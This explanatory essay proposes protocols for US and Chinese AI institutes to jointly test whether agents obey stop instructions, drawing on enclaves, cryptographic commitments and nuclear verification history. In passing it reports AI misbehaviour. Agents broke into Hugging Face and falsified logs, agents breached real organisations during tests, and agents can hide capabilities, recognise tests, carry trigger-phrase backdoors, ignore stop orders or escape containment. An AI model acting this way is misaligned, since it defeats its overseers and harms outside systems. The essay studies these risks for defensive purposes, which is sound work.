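Test questions can leak into training even when nobody means to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it covered. It cites another in which leaks raised the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones. Deliberate misuse would be worse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the test could train a model to hide what it can do.

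*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for secure outside testing protect only the owner of the model. One proposal requires the owner to read and approve all of the tester's code. A rival's institute could hardly accept that, because the review would show the owner what the test contains.

### What each level of access can show

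*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send instructions and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some signals from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets testers train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them read and change all of the model's internal activity. A developer can offer much of this access through an interface on its own servers, without handing over a copy of the weights.

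| What the visitor gets | Question it could help answer in the stop-instruction test | What the host risks |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning | How often does the agent stop? | Little beyond an embarrassing score |
| Internal signals | Does the agent recognise the test without writing that down? | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Training records | Did the developer train the agent on similar scenarios? | Trade secrets about its data |
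| Full weights | Does the agent behave the same when the developer can't intervene? | The whole model |

Queries alone are enough to measure how often an agent stops in ordinary situations. They are much worse at finding rare failures, and Charnock and colleagues report that queries have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors. Two hundred scenarios, or even two million, would almost certainly miss an agent that ignores stop orders only when a particular phrase appears in a file name.

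A model's internal signals can reveal some of what queries miss. In experiments that Charnock and colleagues cite, testers who altered a model's internal activity or weights uncovered dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts had missed. Other researchers have found internal patterns that correspond to lying and honesty. A similar pattern for the belief that it is being tested might expose an agent that behaves well only when watched. The host has some reason to worry about sharing even these signals, because researchers can infer a closed model's size and design from its word probabilities.

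The training records a developer could share range from a list of excluded topics to a full breakdown of the data. A developer can also answer a narrow question without showing any records. For example, OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The answer revealed almost nothing, but METR had to trust OpenAI, and an American institute would be less willing to trust a Chinese developer.

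Time limits what testers can find at any level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Some outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. That would be very little time for a test in two languages with transcripts that reviewers from both sides have to read.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Rivals would want the highest level, the only one at which auditors can rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, a US-China protocol should probably stick to questions where the host would gain little from a successful deception.

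### Sending the test, or sending the model

In the simplest arrangement, the visitor sends its scenarios to the host's servers, the host's agent works through them, and the host returns the transcripts and promises not to keep the scenarios. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. Google is not a neutral judge of this, but the arrangement is plausible between companies that can sue each other. An American institute would struggle to enforce the same contract in Beijing, and might never learn that the host had broken it.

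The visitor also can't see which model is answering, so the host could substitute a more obedient one.

Using each scenario only once would remove much of the risk of leaks, since the host would have no time to train on it before the test and no reason to afterwards. This would suit a one-off project, but a test that the institutes want to repeat every year would need hundreds of new scenarios each time, and the results would be harder to compare from year to year.

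In the opposite layout, the host sends the weights to the visitor, which runs the test on its own machines and then deletes its copy. The host never sees the scenarios. This layout suits the first trials on public models, whose weights the visitor can download. The host would probably refuse to send the weights of an unreleased model, even if export law allowed it. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received the unprotected weights of a leading model so that it could keep its questions secret.

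A neutral institute, perhaps in Singapore, could hold both the model and the scenarios. Neither rival would then have the other's secret, but both would have to trust the third party's staff and computers. The institute would also be an attractive target for thieves.

### Meeting inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where code can run on data that the machine's operator cannot read. It allows a layout in which the model and the scenarios meet without either side seeing the other's:

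1. The institutes agree on the software for the enclave, and one of them rents a suitable machine.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of that software. A hash is a short string computed from a file, which works like a fingerprint because changing the file changes the hash. Each institute compares the signed hash with the one it expects.
3. If the two match, the host uploads its encrypted model and the visitor its encrypted scenarios.
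4. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Nothing runs until both approve.
5. The agent works through the scenarios, and the software releases the results only to the parties named in the agreement.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

The signature is hard to forge because the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates showing that the chip is genuine. The software should be built from public source code that always produces exactly the same file. American and Chinese engineers could then each rebuild it in their own country and check the hash.

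The code needed to run a model can also contain secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

The first trial across two organisations mainly tested whether people could complete such a procedure. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* on a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, the British institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest.

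In 2026 two testers used the method to test a proprietary model with secret prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons, an industry group, had never shown these prompts to any model. Singapore's institute used a separate set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

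The pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The report cites Nvidia's figure of under 5% for the slowdown from encryption. Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, and they would take far longer between an American and a Chinese institute.

The testers still had to trust Google. Gemini's software relied on proprietary code that the engineers couldn't replace within the project, so AVERI agreed to run some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the report on what was running. Google also owned the model and rented out the machine. These arrangements would be a poor basis for a test between rivals.

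Speed, at least, does not rule out using larger models. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a trial that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran on their company's enclave service. The trial ran GLM-5.1, an openly released Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips while a tool copied out the model's internal activity. Encryption made this about 33% slower, compared with about 7% for ordinary use of the model.

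The extra delay comes mainly from how the tool works. A graphics chip normally replays a recorded sequence of operations for each word the model generates. The tool can't read the model's internal activity during a replay, so the main processor has to issue the operations one by one, and the enclave encrypts all of that traffic. In one set of timings, reading the internal activity raised the time for a run from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds without encryption, and encryption raised it to 2.168. Reading the activity therefore added nearly twice as much time as encrypting the traffic. But the weights were already public, so the trial can't show whether a developer would trust an enclave with private ones.

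The stop-instruction test would be harder than any of these trials because the agent's tools and a mock file server would also have to run inside the enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with the software around it. The test software would need to record such a halt as interference by the agent, because otherwise an agent that tampered could appear to have stopped as instructed.

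An enclave protects both sides as long as the chip maker and the machine's operator don't work together against one of them. The chip makers in these trials were American, so a Chinese institute would have to believe that no American agency could get the manufacturer's keys. Tampering with the machine is another risk. Putting the enclave in the host's country, on a machine that the host trusts with its weights, would help. If the protection failed, the visitor would lose a set of invented scenarios that it could replace. The visitor could still receive a false result, so the institutes would need another way to check for cheating.

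### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Ana then says whether he did, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

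A developer could similarly publish a hash of its model's weights, then prove mathematically that a particular reply came from running those weights on a particular prompt. The visitor could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting any chip maker, which makes the method attractive to rivals.

Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model. The computation would add up quickly for an agent that writes thousands of words in each of 200 scenarios. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that privacy tools, including zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves, probably need to become more efficient before testers can rely on them for large computations. The proofs don't automatically hide the questions either. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* notes that two proposals for audits of this kind assume that the model's owner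 can see the whole audit.

For now, proofs are probably most useful for spot checks. For instance, a host might prove that a few short replies came from the model it registered before the test.

### Sealing the scenarios in advance

There is a much cheaper way to stop either side from changing its scenarios after seeing the results. Suppose the institutes run the parallel version of the test, each with 200 scenarios of its own. Before the test, each publishes a sealed fingerprint of every scenario:

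$$c_i = H(r_i \,\|\, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the text of scenario $i$, $r_i$ is a long random number called a salt, and $H$ is a standard hash function applied to the two joined together. In practice nobody can recover the scenario from $c_i$, or find a different scenario with the same fingerprint. Without the salt, a rival could guess likely scenarios, hash each guess and look for a match.

After the test, each side also publishes hashes of its transcripts. The institutes then choose 20 scenarios at random. For each one, the owner reveals the text, the salt and the transcript, and the other side checks that the text and transcript match their published hashes and each other.

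Suppose one institute replaced 20 hard scenarios with easy ones when its agents did badly. The cheating goes unnoticed only if all 20 opened scenarios come from the 180 honest ones. The first has a 180 in 200 chance of being honest, the second 179 in 199, and so on:

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - \frac{180}{200} \times \frac{179}{199} \times \cdots \times \frac{161}{181} \approx 1 - 0.109 = 0.891$$

The chance of catching the swap is therefore about 89%. A smaller swap is harder to catch. An institute would need to replace only 10 failed scenarios to lower its failure rate from 11% to 6%, and opening 20 scenarios would catch that swap about 66% of the time. Opening 40 would raise the chance to about 90%, but each side would then need to write 40 new scenarios before the next round.

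Neither side should choose the sample alone. Each can pick a secret number, publish a salted hash of it, and reveal the number once both hashes are public. The sum of the two numbers then determines the draw. Refusing to reveal a number or open a scenario should count as a failed check.

Before testing, the host should also publish a salted hash of the exact model it will test. According to a study cited by Trask, Messing and colleagues, one leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and published only the best. A published hash would prevent a host from secretly choosing among versions in this way, if the other side can check which model ran.

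An enclave could check all 200 scenarios against their hashes automatically, without opening any of them. In the parallel test without an enclave, an institute could still forge a transcript for a genuine scenario before publishing its hash. To make that harder, the institutes could rerun the opened scenarios with observers from the other side present. Hashes also can't show that the scenarios were hard enough, so the institutes would need to agree on the difficulty in the test plan.

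### The clauses on data

The project agreement should first limit what the files may be used for. For the stop-instruction test, it might let the institutes use them only to measure whether agents stop and to check those measurements. It should explicitly forbid anyone to train a model on the scenarios or transcripts, or to search them for ways to attack the other side's agents. Neither side could fully verify the other's compliance, but stating the permitted uses would at least make clear what counts as a violation.

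The agreement should specify where each file will be stored. A sensible default is for each institute to keep its unopened scenarios and raw transcripts at home and put only agreed extracts on a shared server. It should also cover backups and any cloud provider, since a file stored in Singapore with an automatic copy in Virginia is in both places. Invented files would avoid most legal limits on sending data abroad.

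The institutes may disagree about how long to keep the data. A host would want transcripts of its agent's failures deleted quickly, but nobody can recheck a result once they are gone. The institutes might keep the scores and hashes indefinitely and the transcripts for a year after publication, or longer if either side disputes a result.

Deletion is easiest to check inside an enclave. In the 2024 pilot, the enclave shut down as soon as it had sent the results, and software approved by both sides removed whatever was left. For ordinary servers, Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that switch off automatically and logs of who opened which file. An agreement could also require a signed statement that each listed file has been deleted. None of these measures rules out a hidden copy, so neither side should share a file if it would be seriously harmed by the other keeping a copy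 permanently.

Transcripts can contain personal data even when every document on the mock server is invented. UK AISI asked an agent with almost no access to outside networks to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent worked out the operator's full name, identified the institute, mapped part of its cloud systems and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Such a transcript would be useful to a rival's intelligence service. The institutes should run the tests from accounts that don't carry anyone's name, search the transcripts for personal and technical details before exchanging them, and mark every deletion so the other side can ask about it.

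Both sides should get the same kinds of records about each other's agents, at the same time. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI marked the replies itself, and Google never saw them. A Chinese or American developer would be unlikely to accept a score from the other country on those terms. Under the agreement, the enclave could send the scores to both institutes at once, and the host could read the transcripts of any scenarios the visitor opens afterwards. If one side withholds a record it owes, the other should be free to withhold the matching record until it receives the first.

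## How can joint work be kept secure?

A security plan for joint work has to consider the partner, outsiders and the AI system being tested. Even if two institutes agree on who may see each file, a thief or the AI system could still take the files. The table lists what a joint project could expose and what each of the three might do with it.

| What needs protection | The partner | Third parties | The AI system under test |
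|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copies the model or studies it for weaknesses | Steal it to sell or misuse | Copies itself to another machine |
| Elicitation techniques | Uses them to improve its own models | Use them to get harmful help from public models | Works out what the testers are looking for |
| Weapons-related knowledge | Learns what the other country's specialists know | Use it to build a weapon | Includes it in a file that leaves the test |
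| Site details | Plans later spying or sabotage | Plan a break-in | Finds a way onto other networks |
| Staff | Recruits or pressures them | Deceive or blackmail them | Persuades them to give it more access |

The institutes share an interest in keeping out thieves and containing AI agents, so they can plan those defences together. Defences against each other are harder, because they have to work even if the other side helped to build them.

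The test results need protection too. Anyone who can edit the logs can change an agent's score without modifying the agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, so the stop-instruction test should store its logs on a machine that the agent can't reach.

### Who builds the measuring device?

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with mutual suspicion since the 1990s. Suppose a country declares that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. An inspector wants to check this, but precise measurements could reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier could take the measurements and show only a green or red light.

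Both sides must be able to trust the device, but each will suspect one that the other supplies. The host will suspect that it secretly records or transmits something else, and the visitor will suspect that the light is rigged to turn green whatever is in the container.

Having each side check a device in turn doesn't help much. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers what would have happened if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had supplied a device to the United States or Russia. The host would have examined the device by secret methods, and the IAEA would then have had to check that the host hadn't altered it. A host that rejected the device might not have explained why or even returned it.

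The software that records what an agent does after a stop order raises the same problem. If the American institute installs its own recorder on a Chinese developer's server, the recorder could copy more than the agent's actions, but one that the developer wrote could leave out some of the failures.

### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002

The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent six years looking for a way to confirm that plutonium removed from weapons programmes stayed out of them. Shea, who led the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that every measurement method the partners considered could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on an information barrier that would show whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more of it than an agreed amount.

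*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), a joint paper by American, Russian and IAEA experts, describes the design. One instrument would measure gamma rays to identify the plutonium, which would count as weapons-grade if it contained less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239. Another would count neutrons, and this count and the gamma-ray data together would give the plutonium's mass. Shielding would block radio signals in both directions. The computers would have no hard drives and would hold secret data only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The software would be as short as possible, to leave fewer places for mistakes or deliberate tricks.

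The device would have two modes. In open mode, inspectors could measure plutonium that wasn't secret and look at all the data. In secure mode, they would see only a yes or no, and if anyone broke into the device, a separate circuit would cut the power and erase everything. The measuring equipment would receive no signal indicating the mode, so it couldn't be rigged to give false results only in secure mode. The open tests would therefore be good evidence of how it worked in secure mode. Tests of AI agents don't give the same assurance, because an agent can sometimes recognise a test.

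American engineers built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, and the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode also hid the diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way connection so that the inspectors could be sure the host wasn't using the display to tamper with the device.

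The partners did not solve authentication, which means satisfying the visitor that a device is genuine and works as agreed. Shea expected the host country would have to manufacture each device and certify that it leaked nothing, which ruled out the IAEA's normal ways of checking equipment. He called authentication the agency's most challenging task. The partners agreed to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, but American and Russian leaders ended the project in 2002, declaring it had fulfilled its mandate. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), the two countries never negotiated the agreements with the IAEA that were supposed to follow.

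The scientists carried on without the IAEA. A Russian nuclear weapons institute built a final version with American money and demonstrated it in 2009. Smith and MacArthur note in *AVNG* (2019) that it relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American devices had, which probably made it harder for a visitor to check. Russian security officials were satisfied with the device, according to Mayhew, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it before using it. The work therefore left open whether an international inspector could accept such a device.

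### The UK-Norway Initiative

In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing a simpler information barrier together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it get any, so a leak could have broken the treaty.

In *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), Norway and the United Kingdom describe how each country built one prototype from their joint design. They used ordinary commercial parts and made the electronics easy to inspect. Before a measurement, the visitors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the original away and examine it. After a measurement, they could still examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

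The two countries tried the prototypes in June 2009, in an exercise at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. To lower the risk of a leak, they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear state that was dismantling a bomb, Britain played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took away their phones and watches, and escorted them through the secure area. They issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them. The hosts also supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and their staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could use their own computers in an office outside the secure area.

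The information barrier gave a green light all four times the inspectors used it, but other parts of the exercise worked less well. Some of the seals meant to reveal tampering peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. Nobody authenticated the equipment the host supplied, although the countries looked at parts of that problem separately.

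A more basic weakness was that the inspectors couldn't confirm that the object in the container had ever been the declared bomb, even though they could follow the container from room to room. Arms control experts call this the initialisation problem. The hosts' documents about the bomb's history helped a little, but a host that wanted to cheat could forge them.

Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, perhaps partly because they had become friendlier during the exercise. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments warn that one party may mistake its trust in the other for confidence in the procedure. Rivals trust each other less, so they are less prone to this mistake, but two AI institutes could still make it after months of pleasant meetings.

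In a second exercise, in December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons site where the hosts had been told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The inspectors received no building plans, and the hosts wouldn't discuss how the weapon container was built. Vague terms led to misunderstandings about what the building was for. The inspectors left without fully understanding the building and couldn't find a suitable way to use the radiation detector. The two countries concluded that a host and visitor should agree on detailed procedures beforehand, because a cautious host that has to improvise will restrict almost everything.

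The team improved the device after testing it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012. They adjusted the analysis and tested the device again on standard samples in 2014. Norway and the United Kingdom still described it as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

### What carries over to software and AI chips

Software is easier to authenticate than a radiation detector in one respect, because two copies of a program can be identical, while detectors built from the same design always differ slightly. Comparing hashes will show if anyone has changed a copy. The institutes could write the recorder for the stop-instruction test together, and each could keep a copy to compare with the one on the host's server.

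An AI chip is harder to check than the British-Norwegian device, which was simple enough for inspectors to examine part by part. The chip contains billions of transistors, and examining them closely usually destroys it. The institutes might run the same public model on an American chip and a Chinese one and compare the scores. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently, but a large one would justify investigating. Matching scores would make it less likely that either chip had changed the result, but either could still have leaked information.

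An information barrier can also leak through its answers. Suppose the visitor may ask only whether the agent failed in more than a certain number of the 200 scenarios. The true number could be anything from 0 to 200, which makes 201 possibilities. If the visitor can choose a new threshold each time, each answer can rule out about half of those that remain. Since

$$2^8 = 256 > 201$$

eight answers are enough to find the exact number. If the host wants to conceal it, the project agreement has to fix the threshold and the number of questions before the test.

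The initialisation problem has a close equivalent in AI. A hash can show that the institutes tested the model the developer registered, but not that the developer's customers use the same model. If the agent is already on sale, unannounced comparisons with the public service would help. If it is unreleased, the visitor would have to rely on the developer's records, much as the inspectors in Norway did.

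Faults like those in the Trilateral prototypes would be hard to diagnose inside an enclave. If 40 of the 200 runs crash and the enclave releases only a final score, neither institute can tell why. The institutes should agree on a short list of error codes that the enclave may release, such as "agent crashed" or "file server failed".

The nuclear comparison breaks down because an AI agent, unlike plutonium, might alter the detector or try to escape. A barrier around an agent therefore has to contain it as well as hide it.

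### Defences against tampering

Openly developed tools are the easiest defence, because engineers in both countries can read the code before anyone runs it, though they can still miss flaws. In 2024 a programmer noticed by chance that logins on his computer took about half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source tool. The person who planted it had spent about two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer. Bucknall and colleagues propose rewards for finding such flaws, which would make it more likely that somebody looks for them.

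Reading the source code won't reveal a backdoor that a rigged compiler can add when it turns the source into instructions a machine can run. If both institutes rebuild the recorder at home with the same rigged compiler, their files will match and both will contain the backdoor. Using compilers with different origins reduces this risk.

Britain and Norway wrote the software for their information barrier in two languages to see which version was easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but which needs a compiler. The other was in assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions. Two institutes could do the same for a recorder with a few hundred lines of code, but not for all the software that runs a modern AI model.

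For hardware, the visitor can choose at random between duplicates. Suppose the host supplies ten identical recording devices. The visitor picks one for the test and takes four of the others apart. If the host has rigged two of the ten, the chance that the visitor uses a rigged device and doesn't open the other one is

$$\frac{2}{10} \times \frac{5}{9} \approx 0.11$$

A host that rigs two devices has an 11% chance of cheating successfully and a 67% chance that the visitor opens at least one rigged device. Rigging any other number makes success less likely. The same method protects the host if the visitor supplies the devices. The British-Norwegian design used a similar idea in its module swaps.

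This assumes that an expert who opens a rigged device will recognise the tampering. If all ten devices share a hidden flaw from the design or the factory, choosing among them at random doesn't help. Destroying four simple recorders is affordable, but destroying four AI servers, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, is not. The visitor usually can't open the device it used, because that device may still contain the host's secrets.

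### Networks, staff and security levels

The machine that runs the agent should be on a separate network with no connection to the internet or to either institute's offices. Staff would bring in approved files and take out approved results through a transfer computer that both sides have inspected. The exercise in Norway had a similar layout, with a secure area, a controlled entrance and an office for the inspectors. Moving data and equipment between these areas was more complicated than it looked. People under time pressure tend to take shortcuts, such as using a memory stick or connecting the machine temporarily for a software update, so the agreement should include a procedure for urgent updates.

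A host should also review all of a visitor's requests together. Norway and the United Kingdom found that pieces of information that seem harmless separately can be sensitive in combination. For instance, a server's model, cooling system and electricity use might together reveal how much computing power a laboratory has. The host can agree to requests in principle and give final approval once it has seen the whole list.

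Each institute would vet its own staff and give the other a list of names. The hosts in Norway asked every inspector for a short CV. If the United States and China exchanged lists like that, their intelligence services could use them to find people to recruit, so a list should contain only what the host needs to confirm each person's identity. Either side should be able to refuse a visitor without giving a reason, but only before a deadline, so that it can't use refusals to delay a test. A vetted employee could still change sides later, so important steps, such as copying weights or changing the recorder, should need two people, one from each institute where possible.

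The agreement can name a security level for the model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the states that are best at hacking, and level 5 should withstand those states' highest-priority operations. RAND expected that protecting weights against the most capable attackers would take years of further investment.

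The United States and China are both among those states. An unreleased model that either government badly wanted would need level 5, which is another reason to start with public models. Public models need no protection against theft, but the institutes still have to make sure nobody has altered their copy.

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop general standards for protecting weights while keeping their own measures confidential, as countries have done with encryption standards. They also propose research on how a third party could confirm that a developer's security is adequate without getting access to the weights. A certificate that a site meets level 3 would be a kind of information barrier, since a visitor would learn the level without seeing the alarms or passwords. But a level describes the attacks a site should withstand, and nobody can be sure the site will withstand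 them until a capable attacker tries.

### When agents leave the test

In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems during developers' tests, as in the Hugging Face break-in that VOA described. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These American developers are among the most experienced in the world, so two institutes working together for the first time, in two languages, should expect to make mistakes too.

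If testers tell an agent that everything around it is simulated, but a wrong setting connects it to the internet, the agent may attack a hospital's real server as part of the exercise. The stop-instruction test is less risky because it involves no hacking, but its agents still use tools and work on long jobs, and the testers are looking for agents that carry on when told to stop.

The project agreement should make one institute responsible for ensuring that the agent can't reach anything outside the test. Otherwise the developer may assume the testers have blocked internet access, while the testers assume the cloud provider has done it. The natural choice is the institute that operates the machines, and it should name a person to sign off every run. The agreement should also settle who pays if an agent damages someone else's system.

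Someone who didn't set up the test should check the isolation before each run. The checker would confirm that the machine can't contact the outside world and that every service the agent can use is an imitation. The institutes should repeat the check after any change. If each side sends its own checker and each misses 10% of faults, only 1% of faults will get past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Checkers who use the same checklist will tend to miss the same faults, so each side should write its own.

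Both institutes need the power to halt a run at any time without asking the other. They can't rely on telling the agent to stop, because this project is testing whether it obeys. The emergency stop has to cut the power or the network from outside, as the circuit in the Trilateral device did. Each side also needs someone awake who can use it. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a run that starts at nine in the morning in Beijing starts in the evening in Washington.

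An institute could abuse its power to halt a run by using it when its own country's agent is doing badly. The institutes should therefore record every halt, keep the logs and count halted runs separately from completed ones. Restarting should require signatures from both institutes and a new isolation check. If the halt followed a suspected escape, neither side should restart until they know which systems the agent reached and have told the owners.

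## What may be published, and who decides?

After the runs, the two institutes will have an overall failure rate, hundreds of transcripts and possibly a description of how to make an agent ignore a stop order. The failure rate is useful to anyone who buys or regulates agents, but the description would also help someone misuse one. A single publication rule for all the results would therefore release too much or too little.

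Outsiders can check a result only if they can see how the institutes got it. A promise to publish also discourages hoarding, since an institute that finds a more reliable way to halt agents through the joint runs has to share the method. But a government whose leading developer does badly may try to suppress the result or leave the project.

### Earlier disputes over publication

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began fusion research in secret, partly because a working machine might supply neutrons for making plutonium. In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov surprised a British audience at the Harwell laboratory by describing Soviet experiments openly. He also warned that such experiments can produce neutrons without reaching the temperatures a reactor needs.

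British scientists detected neutrons from their fusion machine, ZETA, in 1957. Britain had agreed to release fusion results jointly with the United States, so it waited until January 1958, while British newspapers accused the Americans of holding up the news. The ZETA team then announced that the neutrons probably came from fusion, but withdrew the claim in May after a colleague measured them more carefully. That August, just before a United Nations conference in Geneva, the American and British governments declassified the field. They had decided that fusion research had little military value and that a power station was a long way off. Scientists at the conference found that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had independently tried several of the same designs. The new openness made the British visit to Moscow in 1969 possible.

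In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open American science. In August 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of more than 100 papers from a conference in San Diego at the last minute. The next month a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported that the Soviets had acquired a lot of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open publication.

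The Corson panel wanted university research to stay open unless the government classified it or it fell into a small grey area. Work would fall into the grey area only if the field was moving quickly from basic science to application, the work had direct military uses, the Soviets would gain a significant military benefit soon, and they couldn't easily get the knowledge elsewhere. Scientists would send such a paper to the journal and the government at the same time. Officials would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order any. The government could still classify work it had funded.

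Under President Reagan's directive of September 1985, an agency that wants to restrict fundamental research on security grounds must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before it awards funding. Later administrations kept this policy, but sponsors haven't always followed it. University associations have since counted well over 100 research awards with clauses that restricted publication or the participation of foreigners.

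In 2011 a dispute began over whether to publish two finished studies of how altered H5N1 bird flu viruses could spread through the air between ferrets. Teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had submitted the papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, weighed the risk of misuse against the benefit to public health. In December it recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. The recommendation was not binding, and the final decision belonged to the journals.

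Withholding the methods proved impractical, because nobody had a lawful and workable way to give them only to the scientists who needed them. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing one paper unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government also required an export licence for the Dutch paper, and granted it. Both papers appeared in full by June. Nobody is known to have misused them, though that is weak evidence that publication was safe. The US government responded by moving some of the review earlier, to when agencies decide what to fund.

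Researchers who find flaws in software mostly avoid such case-by-case arguments by setting a publication deadline themselves. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details. If the maker releases a fix within that time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it.

In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft complained that this put its customers at risk, and Google soon added a grace period for fixes that are nearly ready. The deadlines seem to speed up repairs. Project Zero reported that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, although the figures come from the team that sets the deadline.

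Since September 2021, China has generally forbidden researchers to publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, or to tell any foreign organisation other than the maker about an unpublished one. If a way to make an agent ignore stop orders counts as a flaw, a Chinese institute could report it to the American developer but might not be allowed to tell the American institute. The two sides need a written answer on this from the Chinese authorities before they start.

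### How AI bodies publish now

The AI safety institutes now disclose less about the models they test, but no less about their methods. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on its first joint exercise, names the model tested and shows one of Singapore's scores before and after correction. The institutes also discussed agreeing on how to report negative results.

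For the third exercise, Seah and colleagues describe the methods at length and show how many fraud and data-leak tasks came from each of seven public datasets and from Kenya. But they call the models A to F, and describe agent A only as a larger model with closed weights. Anonymity probably makes it easier to publish poor results without a dispute with the developer, but outsiders can't rerun the test to settle the mix-up between models E and F.

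Publishing the difficulties has already led to more research. After the third exercise, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes ran a joint evaluation of how agents mishandle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026).

The International AI Safety Report involves many more governments. It reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the drafting rules. Countries nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. The chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, tries to reach consensus with them but has the final say on the content, including the wording. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

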